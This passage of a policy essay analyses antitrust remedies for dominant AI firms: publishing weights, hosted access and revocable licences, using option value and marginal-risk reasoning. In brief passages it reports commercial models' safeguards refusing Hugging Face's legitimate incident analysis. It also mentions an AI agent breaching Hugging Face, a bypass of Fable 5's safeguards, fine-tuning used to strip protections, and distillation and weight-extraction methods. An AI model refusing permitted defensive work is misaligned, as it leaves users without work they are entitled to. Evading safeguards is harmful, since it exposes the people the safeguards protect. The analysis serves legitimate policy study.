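An AI model, however, may not be competitive after a year, whereas a telephone line was still useful after ten. Permanent access would protect the start-up from losing the model, but not from the company releasing a better one. An investor deciding whether to fund the start-up would have to consider both risks.

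### How long one published model would help

If a court ordered a company to publish one leading model and the model's successors stayed closed, the effect on the company's main market would probably be short-lived, because other free models would soon catch up. The permanent licence would then give rivals little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

The Bell patents stayed useful for new work longer because many covered basic inventions that engineers could use in very different products. A published AI model may also stay useful for some jobs. A company that reads medical forms or sorts customer complaints may not need the newest model, and may prefer one that never changes. Developers could also adapt the published model for languages or industries that its maker had ignored. They would gain much less if existing open models were already good enough for those jobs.

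The Bell study also suggests that publishing the weights could encourage innovation in other industries while doing little for the market at issue in the lawsuit. Suppose the AI company had become dominant by paying phone makers to install only its assistant. A rival with the same weights still couldn't get its assistant installed on those phones. The court would have to end the exclusive contracts first, and rivals might then be able to compete with their own models.

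Requiring publication of every new model for several years would help rivals for longer. The General Electric judgment required the company to license its future patents at reasonable royalties for five years, and the Bell decree also let AT&T charge for later inventions, which preserved some reward for continuing research. An AI company that had to give away each model on the day it was finished would have much less reason to pay for training the next one. A delay before each publication would protect more of that reward, but if it lasted longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones, rivals would receive little they did not already have.

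## Weighing an irreversible step: the value of being able to stop

A judge who orders a company to publish its weights gives up the chance to change course later. Economists call the value of that chance "option value," an idea they developed in the 1970s for decisions about land and roads. Applying it sets a stricter test for the court: publication must do more good than harm, and publishing now must also be better than waiting and deciding with more information.

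### Where the idea comes from

Suppose a government can build on a stretch of wild land now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. If it builds, it cannot get the wild land back. Analysts used to estimate the average future benefit of each use and pick the larger total. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method favours building too much because it ignores what the government will learn in the meantime. Henry, whose example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, proved that the method leads planners to make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

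Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reason in a short formula. Let D be the later benefit of developing the land and P the later benefit of preserving it, both unknown today. A government that waits will see the true values and take the larger one, while a government that decides today can only compare averages. Option value is the difference:

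option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here E means the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen. Choosing after learning what happens does at least as well, on average, as choosing beforehand, so option value is never negative. Fisher also shows that an investor deciding whether to postpone building a factory would calculate the same quantity.

Option value disappears if the future is certain, if the government can undo the step, or if waiting will teach it nothing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the same three conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis. The result is also less secure when a decision-maker can take only part of the step, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. Publishing a particular model is close to all or nothing, because others can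 spread it from a single public copy.

None of this rules out irreversible steps. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares option value to a tax on the irreversible choice. If building on the land would still be worthwhile after the tax, the government should build at once.

### A two-period example

In a hypothetical case, a court can order a company either to publish a model's weights or to provide hosted access. Publication brings competition benefits worth 100 in each of two periods. Hosted access brings 70 per period, because rivals cannot adapt the model as freely. Researchers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hazard after the first period. If they do, the hazard will cause 1,000 in harm in the second period if the model is still available. The court can have a hosted model switched off, but it can do nothing about published weights.

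| The court's choice | Period one | Period two, no hazard (probability 0.9) | Period two, hazard (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 100 | 100 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 100 |
| Host, then publish if no hazard appears | 70 | 100 | 0 | 160 |
| Host in both periods, but stop if a hazard appears | 70 | 70 | 0 | 133 |
| Do nothing, then publish if no hazard appears | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
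| Never give access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hosting the model first and publishing only if no hazard appears is worth 70 + 0.9 × 100 = 160. Publishing at once is worth 100, which is its benefits of 200 minus an expected harm of 100. A court that compared immediate publication only with doing nothing would order it and miss the better option.

The ability to react to the discovery adds 90 to the value of hosting first. That 90 is the option value, and it is three times the 30 that the court gives up by waiting. A judge who used averages would miss it, because publication has an average value of zero in the second period, when the expected harm of 100 cancels the benefit of 100. Hosting first would then seem worth only the 70 from the first period, and publishing at once would look better by 30.

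The fourth row of the table shows pure delay, in which rivals get nothing in the first period. Waiting is then worth less than publishing at once, even though the court learns just as much. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the temporary remedy delivers at least 10 of the possible 100.

The same comparison works for other hazards. Let p be the probability of the hazard and H the harm it would cause. Publishing at once is worth 200 − pH. Hosting first is worth 70 + 100(1 − p), or 170 − 100p. Hosting first is therefore better when

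p(H − 100) > 30

If the hazard appears, a court that waited avoids the harm H but loses the 100 that publication would have brought in the second period. The left side is this net saving multiplied by the probability that the hazard appears. The right side is the benefit lost in the first period by waiting. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 900 = 90, so waiting is better by 60.

So far we have assumed that the court can stop all the harm by switching the model off. In practice some of it may continue, depending on how the company provided access. If a share r of the harm survives withdrawal, hosting first is worth 160 − 100r. At r = 0.2 it is worth 140, still clearly better than publishing at once. At r = 0.6 it is worth 100, the same as publishing at once, so hosting first is better only if cancelling the order would prevent more than 40% of the harm.

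### Counting only the harm that publication adds

H should include only marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other means. Suppose criminals can already download a slightly weaker model, and this cuts the added harm in the example from 1,000 to 100. The left side of the rule then falls to zero. Publishing at once is worth 190 and hosting first is still worth 160, so the court would lose 30 by waiting and gain nothing.

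In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that, in an experiment, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to the group's *Open-weight models*. If a court published another model with the same ability, it would add little to that particular danger, but it would add much more by publishing a model that could find flaws nobody had fixed.

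Developers can measure marginal risk before a release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies of them to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and compared the results with those of existing open models. Another open model generally scored about as well, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of risk. A court would do better to get such a comparison from someone other than the company resisting the order.

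The gap between open and closed models limits how long a court can usefully wait. This gap, which the *Recommendations* in NTIA's 2024 report call the "policymaking runway", is the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Once an open model has the ability, keeping one closed model private prevents much less harm.

For general abilities, Epoch AI found the same four-month gap as Mozilla, averaged over the first five months of 2026. Open models were 8 points behind on its capabilities index in that period, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at about three months, so the gap has not been shrinking steadily.

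The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. AISI treats the simulated-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

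A gap of a few months between open and closed models matters more when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks more than twice as long. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Even the best open model can be far behind the best closed models at something dangerous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 set a new open-weight record when British and American government testers examined its cyber abilities, but trailed the leading American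 models by a wide margin.

To be useful to a court, information about a hazard therefore has to arrive soon. If a hazard comes to light in the fifth month of hosted access, and open models will not have the same ability until the seventh, switching the model off gives defenders about two months to prepare. If it comes to light after a year, switching the model off may achieve almost nothing, because anyone can download a similar one. Switching it off would still help if open models had failed to match the ability, so a court should look at how far they lag on the particular hazard rather than on average.

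### Who has to wait when weights stay private

Keeping weights private improves safety only if it delays the people who would misuse them. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software, often on small budgets.

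Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. He assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights but that the safeguards still deter some casual misuse.

If the weights stay private, sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute. A group with a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication helps a group only if it would otherwise still lack a substitute, so e^(−λt) is also the average share of the model's capability that publication adds for that group.

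In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, a wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, a wait of about 1.43 years. If the model were equally useful to both, then one year after release, publication would have added about 39% of the model's capability for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so publication would give them nearly all of the model's capability.

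Withholding weights therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. But it delays opportunistic attackers most of all, so publication is not necessarily better. In Commey's model, publication becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated attackers can find substitutes quickly enough, but if casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe, controlled access remains better however quickly they find them.

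In the baseline result, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then publication with few restrictions. But Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. He also tried 2,048 other combinations of inputs, in which publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3% and controlled access in 18.3%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32.3% when he widened them. These shares depend too much on the chosen ranges to be read as probabilities.

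A court can learn more from how the shares change with the benefits of openness than from the shares themselves. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits were low, but in only 6.5% when they were high. An antitrust court has already found that competition is suffering, so it has more reason than a safety regulator to expect large benefits from openness, provided that publication would help rivals.

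An incident from July 2026 illustrates why defenders may need models they can run themselves. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Commey lists the frequency of such refusals among six quantities that nobody has measured. The others include how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

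Commey's model leaves out learning, which is what makes waiting valuable in the two-period example. The developer commits to a policy at the start, and early access for defenders always ends in publication, whatever they discover. Commey also assumes a fixed value for the harm from being unable to recall the weights. If a court could cancel publication after bad news, early access would be worth at least as much as in the model, and possibly much more.

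### When publication is the way to learn

A supporter of publication could object that people learn little about a model while it is kept private. NTIA similarly argued in 2024 that prohibiting the release of weights would limit the gathering of evidence needed for a later decision. Outside researchers can examine published weights directly, and thousands of users will try things the developer's staff never thought of.

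Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for waiting weakens when only the irreversible act can produce the information. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is any. They contrast this with uncertainty about what a wild place is worth. Biologists can study whether its plants have medical uses, for example, without building anything there.

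The two-period example shows how much a court would have to learn from hosted access to justify waiting. Suppose that hosting reveals an existing hazard with probability s. If the hazard stays hidden, the court publishes the weights in the second period and the harm follows. Hosting first is then worth 70 + 90s, while publishing at once is worth 100. Hosting first is therefore better if s is greater than one third, so a trial period can be worthwhile even if it misses most hazards.

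Whether hosted access would pass that test depends on the hazard. The provider can see what customers ask for, and testers can measure how well the model finds security flaws. Approved researchers could also study the weights under a licence. It is harder to predict what people will do with altered copies, and a court may find that out only by ordering publication.

That knowledge would come too late for the published model, but it could improve decisions about later ones. A court that expects to order several releases rather than just one therefore has more reason to start with an old or small model, much as an oil company drills a test well before building a platform.

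### Probabilities that nobody knows

No one can say whether the chance of a serious hazard is 10% or 1%. The rule does not remove this uncertainty, but the court only has to decide whether the probability is above or below a threshold, p = 30/(H − 100), which is easier than estimating it exactly.

| Harm that publication would add | Lowest probability at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100 or less | None: publishing at once is always better |
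| 400 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 3,100 | 1% |
| 30,100 | 0.1% |

If the added harm is 1,000, experts who put the probability at 5% and at 20% differ by a factor of four, but both should advise waiting. If one says 1% and another says 5%, their disagreement affects whether to wait, and the court has to look into it.

The last row shows how a company could abuse the rule by describing a catastrophe so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify waiting forever. A judge can guard against this by asking how the harm would happen and which steps existing models cannot already help with. The company should also say what evidence would change its mind, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if some result of the trial period could lead to publication.

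Rivals are biased the other way, because they would gain from publication while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Commey argues more generally that a developer's private interest can favour either too much restriction or too much openness, since weak liability shields it from the full consequences of either mistake.

A court would have more freedom to consider a small risk when designing a remedy than when ruling on a stay. A stay may require certain and imminent harm, and a 5% chance of disaster could hardly count as that. But a judge choosing between two remedies can reasonably prefer the one that leaves room to respond to that risk.

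### Monopoly and the errors that correct themselves

Waiting can also cause permanent damage. If rivals go out of business during the first period, fewer companies will be able to use the weights when they are published in the second. In the example, hosting first remains better unless the delay reduces the benefit of publication from 100 to about 33 or less.

This margin is comfortable only if hosted access works properly. If the monopolist's service is so poor that hosted access brings 20 instead of 70, delayed publication has to bring at least 89. Waiting would then be the wrong choice if it reduced the benefit of publication by little more than a tenth. The quality of the temporary remedy can therefore matter as much as the size of the hazard.

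In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that courts should be slower to condemn business practices. If a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, he reasoned, the monopolist's high prices will eventually attract competitors, so the mistake tends to correct itself. If it wrongly condemns a useful practice, the decision becomes a precedent that other firms must follow, and the benefits "may be lost for good".

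Baker (2015) replies in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* that monopolies often outlast bad precedents. General Motors, IBM and Kodak lost their dominance only after decades. A study of 81 international cartels found that they lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust enforcers had ended most of them. By contrast, the Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one mistaken antitrust precedent and ten years to overrule another. Lower courts and Congress can also limit a bad precedent before the Supreme Court revisits it.

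Easterbrook and Baker were arguing about which conduct the law should forbid, whereas a court choosing a remedy has already found a violation. But Easterbrook's worry about permanent mistakes applies more strongly to published weights than to precedents. Baker's ways of correcting a precedent all change the rule for the future, which does nothing about weights already public.

Baker's evidence is still a good reason not to leave the monopoly alone. The short gap between open and closed models suggests that a company dominant only because its model is better could lose its lead within months, but one whose exclusive contracts keep rivals off phones could stay dominant for much longer, whatever free models exist. The self-correction Easterbrook describes may never happen in that company's market.

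Without publishing the weights, a court can still act against the monopoly by ordering hosted access and ending the exclusive contracts, then strengthen the order if competition does not recover. But this correction can be slow. In the shoe machinery case, fifteen years passed between the first restrictions and the ruling that the government could ask for a stronger remedy. An AI start-up probably would not survive that long with inadequate access.

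## Hosted access and revocable licences: what withdrawal leaves behind

A court can give rivals access to a model without making its weights public. It can order the company to run the model for them, or to give the weights to named recipients under a revocable licence. The court can later end either kind of access, but a rival that has used the model for two years keeps part of what it gained, possibly including its own model trained on the original's outputs.

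### How hosted access works and how it ends

A business that uses a hosted model has an account and a key, a long string of characters that its software attaches to every request. The provider's machines check the key and the customer's usage limit. Many providers also run the text through a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests. If the request passes these checks, the model computes an answer and the provider sends it back. The provider can keep a record of the whole exchange.

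A rival can build a complete product on hosted access. It writes the model's instructions, connects the model to its own data and designs the user interface. If the provider allows fine-tuning, an insurance start-up might upload 5,000 examples of good answers to customers' questions. The provider trains an altered version on its own machines and gives the start-up a name to call it by, but not the altered weights. If access ends, the start-up can no longer use that version, but it still has its examples and can use them to fine-tune another company's model.

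Hosted fine-tuning gives a rival less freedom than the weights would, because the provider chooses the training method and how much customers may change, and can retire the underlying model. Hosted fine-tuning also carries some risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove the model's protections. But the provider can detect such an attempt and cut off the customer.

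A provider can easily cut off a customer by rejecting its access key. It can also take milder steps, such as slowing the customer's access or blocking one kind of request. The contract usually gives the provider broad discretion. Anthropic's commercial terms published in 2025 let the company end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. They also let it suspend service if it reasonably believed that the customer was breaking certain rules, or if supplying the service became materially more expensive.

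The same terms barred customers from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model without permission. OpenAI has a similar rule against training competing models. A court that ordered access for rivals "on standard terms" might therefore give them very little unless the order replaced those clauses.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

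The Commerce Department issued the order under export control law, for reasons unrelated to antitrust, but it is a rare example of a government forcing the withdrawal of a leading hosted model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American customers lost access too, although the order did not name them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

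The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small. But it named the models it tested, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model on which outsiders could check the results.

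Access returned in steps. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

The service also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. When the classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered instead.

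No total for customers' losses appears to be public, but the kinds of loss are fairly clear. A programmer who writes as theahura (2026), in *Tech Things*, described an AI agent stopping mid-job. The programmer suspected a login problem, then a usage limit, then a fault in the team's own software, before a friend explained that the government had banned the model. Companies whose products called Fable 5 had to find those calls and redirect them to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that developers and customers might now need controls based on their users' nationality.

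Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that it weakened defenders while Z.ai filled the gap with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no similar order could have recalled.

The withdrawal stopped customers from getting new answers, but they kept the ones they already had. Programs that Fable 5 had written still ran, and a security team that had used Mythos 5 to find a flaw still knew about it, as would an attacker who had done the same. The models had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built much on them. A withdrawal after two years would be far more disruptive, and customers would also keep far more of what the models had produced.

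A court ordering hosted access could avoid two of the problems by requiring the provider to verify each customer's identity and to keep an older model available. Verification would let the provider later cut off one customer without cutting off the rest. Keeping an older model available would give customers something to fall back on, as they had with Opus 4.8.

### Models trained on the answers

A customer that loses access keeps the answers it has saved. With enough of them, it can train its own model by distillation, and that model keeps working after the provider closes the account.

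In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford University and colleagues showed that as few as 1,000 answers from a hosted model can improve another model. They collected about 59,000 questions and had a hosted Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answers. They then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the best 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia AI chips. The Qwen model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Google model scored 60%.

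Copying a whole model would take many more than 1,000 answers. Qwen had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples probably taught it mainly to reason at length. A rival would also need examples covering law, medicine and programming, and some abilities may not carry over. But a court should assume that a capable rival with two years of access could copy much of what it wanted from the model.

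Companies have collected answers on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. These figures come from the accuser, and they do not measure how much the three developers' models improved as a result. They suggest that a provider can miss a large campaign for some time, even when its terms forbid such campaigns and it is looking for them.

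Providers can make distillation harder by limiting the number of requests, looking for accounts that behave alike, and hiding the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. OpenAI and Google now usually show customers a summary of the reasoning instead. Each of these measures also makes the service worse for an honest rival, and a dominant company could use distillation as an excuse to impose them.

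The law on distillation is also unsettled. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that in September 2026 the US Justice Department defended training on copyrighted text as fair use, while Washington treats Chinese developers' training on American models' outputs as a "malicious attack". A provider that wants to stop distillation therefore relies heavily on its contract, which binds the customer but not anyone who later gets the model's answers from that customer.

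Distillation also affects safety. In Commey's model, attackers' different routes to a substitute add up. If theft, distillation and resold access succeed at constant and independent rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ per year, the overall rate is

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃

Suppose court-ordered access for many new customers made distillation easier and added 0.30 per year to the baseline rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers. Their average wait would fall by about three months, from 1.05 years to 0.8. The 0.30 is illustrative, but a court can influence the actual increase by deciding how many customers qualify and how carefully the provider checks them.

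A judge could also decide that distillation is part of the remedy. A rival with its own distilled model no longer depends on the dominant company, which is good for competition. But that model would survive a reversal on appeal, so permission to distil brings hosted access closer to publication. An order for hosted AI would need to address training as directly as Judge Mehta did for Google's live results, because permission to "use the service to compete" could easily cover training.

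### Licences to hold the weights

A revocable licence gives a limited number of recipients most of the practical advantages of publication. They can choose their own fine-tuning method, study how the model works, and keep running it if the developer's servers fail.

Licences for open-weight models already contain termination clauses. Meta can end its Llama 3 licence if a user breaks any of the terms, and the user must then delete the files and stop using them. Google's terms for Gemma 3, released in 2025, also required the user to delete altered versions, which were defined to include other models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma. This clause is a useful precedent for a court that wants distilled models deleted when a licence ends.

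But Meta and Google offered these terms to the general public. They could not visit every user, so the duty to delete depended largely on the user's honesty. A court-ordered licence could secure deletion more reliably because it would have few recipients, and each would want to stay in business and on good terms with the court.

Such a licence would name the company that may hold the weights and the places where it may keep them. The company could run and fine-tune the model for its own products but not pass the files to anyone else. It would have to encrypt stored copies, limit which employees can access them, and restrict how much data can leave the machines, since a thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes to steal a large model. It would also have to log every copy, so that an independent auditor could compare the log with what is on the machines.

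The grounds for ending the licence also need care. Good grounds would be the recipient passing on the weights, its failure to fix a serious security weakness, or reversal of the order on appeal. A newly discovered hazard might justify termination even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. The recipient's success in taking customers from the dominant company should never be a ground, even if the company describes it as something else.

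When the licence ends, the recipient has to delete the original files, the backups and the fine-tuned versions. A senior employee can certify the deletion, and the auditor can check the machines on the list but cannot prove that nobody made another copy. The threat of contempt of court or a large payment is a real deterrent for an established firm, but may not worry an employee who is about to leave or a foreign intelligence service that has already broken in.

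In January 2024, an unreleased model from the French AI company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the copy, which can help trace a leak but cannot bring the files back.

The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak in T years is

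1 − (1 − q)^(nT)

With three recipients and a 2% chance of a leak from each per year, the risk over three years is about 17%. With ten recipients it is about 45%. Nobody knows the true value of q, and one weak supplier could expose several recipients at once. But the formula shows why a judge should hesitate to license every company that asks. After a single leak, the public has the weights, and the licence terms restrict only the recipients who still follow them.

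### What secure hardware can enforce

A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run them, so whoever controls the computer can copy them. Some modern chips reduce this problem with confidential computing, which keeps the weights in a protected part of the machine that even its administrator is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia's AI chips have offered this since the H100 generation.

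The recipient gets encrypted files, which are useless without a key. When its machine starts up, the chips produce a signed report of the software that is running. A separate server, controlled by the licensor or a neutral party, checks the report and sends the key only if the software is an approved version. That software can be designed to request a new key every day and to stop if none arrives. Withholding the next key then ends the licence and makes the recipient's copy unreadable, so nobody has to trust the recipient's promise to delete it.

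The same method can keep fine-tuned versions inside the protected area, so that they stop working too. It can also limit the model to a set number of machines and require the software to keep a log. It cannot control answers that have left the machine, so it cannot prevent distillation. It also cannot remove what the recipient's engineers have learned.

It is also weakest against a person who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secrets from Intel and AMD processors. With those secrets they could forge the reports meant to prove a machine is secure, including those that protect work on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack takes skill and physical access, but a licensee already has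 physical access to its own machines.

A court could deal with this by placing the machines in a data centre that neither the licensee nor the dominant company runs. The licensee would control the model's software but have no physical access to the hardware. This would give up some independence and make the licence more like hosted access with a neutral host. That may be a sensible compromise for a very capable model, but for an older one, the cost of special hardware could exceed the harm it prevents.

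### What remains when access ends

| What the recipient gained | After hosted access ends | After a revocable licence ends | After a publication order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff remember what worked | Staff also know more about how the model works inside | Anyone can go on studying the model |
| Stored outputs | Remain, unless the recipient obeys a duty to delete them | The same, and the provider may have no record of them | Remain, and people can produce more |
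| Models trained by distillation | Keep working; removal needs a contract term and proof | Keep working unless the licence covers them and an auditor finds them | Keep working, and people can train more |
| Fine-tuned versions | Stop, because they are on the provider's machines | The recipient must delete them; secure hardware may disable them | Keep working |
| Leaked copies | None from customers, who never had the weights; a thief's copy would keep working | Keep working | No leak is necessary, since anyone may already have a copy |

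Someone could steal the weights from the provider under any of these arrangements, or even if the court orders nothing. Ordinary requests can also reveal a little about the weights. In 2024 researchers recovered one complete layer of each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending carefully chosen requests. OpenAI then changed its service to make the attack harder. One layer is not nearly enough for a working copy, so distillation is the more important loss.

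The table also shows why longer access is less reversible than shorter access. Each month the service runs, it adds outputs that a customer can train on, so the share of the harm that withdrawal could still prevent shrinks. In the earlier calculation, that share determined whether hosting first was worthwhile.

### Who should be able to end access

Ordinary hosted access lets the dominant company cut off its customers, and companies do this to competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to its Claude models that it gave Windsurf, a maker of programming software, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after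 another company bought it.

No court had found Anthropic dominant in that market, and companies are normally free to choose their customers. But an antitrust remedy of this kind is meant to let rivals buy the service, so the order should bar the provider from ending access for commercial reasons.

This is not enough by itself, because a company can restrict access without closing an account. A week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to take it out of ordinary subscriptions and charge for it separately. It postponed the change after complaints, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports. Scarce computing power may justify such a change, but a large price increase can be as final as a cut-off for a rival with thin profits. The order has to cover price, speed and the choice of models, and somebody has to measure them.

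Commey notes that hosted access may also expose customers' requests and the model's answers to the provider. A rival using the model would then reveal its product plans to a competitor. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, a reasonable safety measure. A court could allow such records but bar staff who develop and sell competing products from seeing them.

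A neutral host would further reduce the company's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, so the arrangement is technically familiar. Windsurf bought some access from other hosts after the cut-off, though it could not get enough. But the three cloud companies also develop AI and have invested in Anthropic, so a court might want a host with less at stake. A neutral host also would not protect access from the government, as the models became unavailable on the big cloud services too in June 2026.

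Even with a neutral host, the company needs some power to act alone, because it may see an attack before anyone else does. It should act only on specific evidence about a particular customer, such as records showing that somebody has stolen the customer's key or is using the account to break into computers. It should suspend only that account and give the evidence to the court's monitor at once, and the suspension should lapse unless an independent person confirms it. Similarly, Google must inform the Technical Committee when it acts against a recipient of its search results.

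Suspected distillation is harder to establish, since heavy use can look the same whether a rival is serving a million customers or collecting training data. The monitor should not have to take the dominant company's word that distillation occurred. It could compare the rival's requests with its sales and ask to see how the rival trained its own models.

A regulator is better placed to judge a danger in the model itself, which affects every customer, because it can compare several companies' models and use secret intelligence. Before suspending a model, it should have to show that the model adds a serious danger beyond what other models already make possible, and that suspension would reduce that danger. The June order fell well short of that. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Transformer's *Washington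 made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the administration had created an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

One defence of the government is that officials sometimes have to act before the tests are finished. If Fable 5 really had given attackers a new way into banks or power companies, 19 days without it would have done little harm by comparison. This argument supports a short suspension on thin evidence, provided that extending it requires much stronger evidence. It does not support withholding the reasons from the company that has to fix the problem.

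Anthropic has proposed a scale that could help, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator should be wary of adopting a scale written by the companies it regulates, although these four measures are the right ones to use.

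Regulators can also misuse the power to withdraw access. At the time of the order, the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, describes a de facto licensing system whose written framework the government has not published. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the action against the models may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's, and calls for compulsory disclosure and court review. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also doubted that export law fitted the case. The list of controlled items had no category for model weights, because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created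 one.

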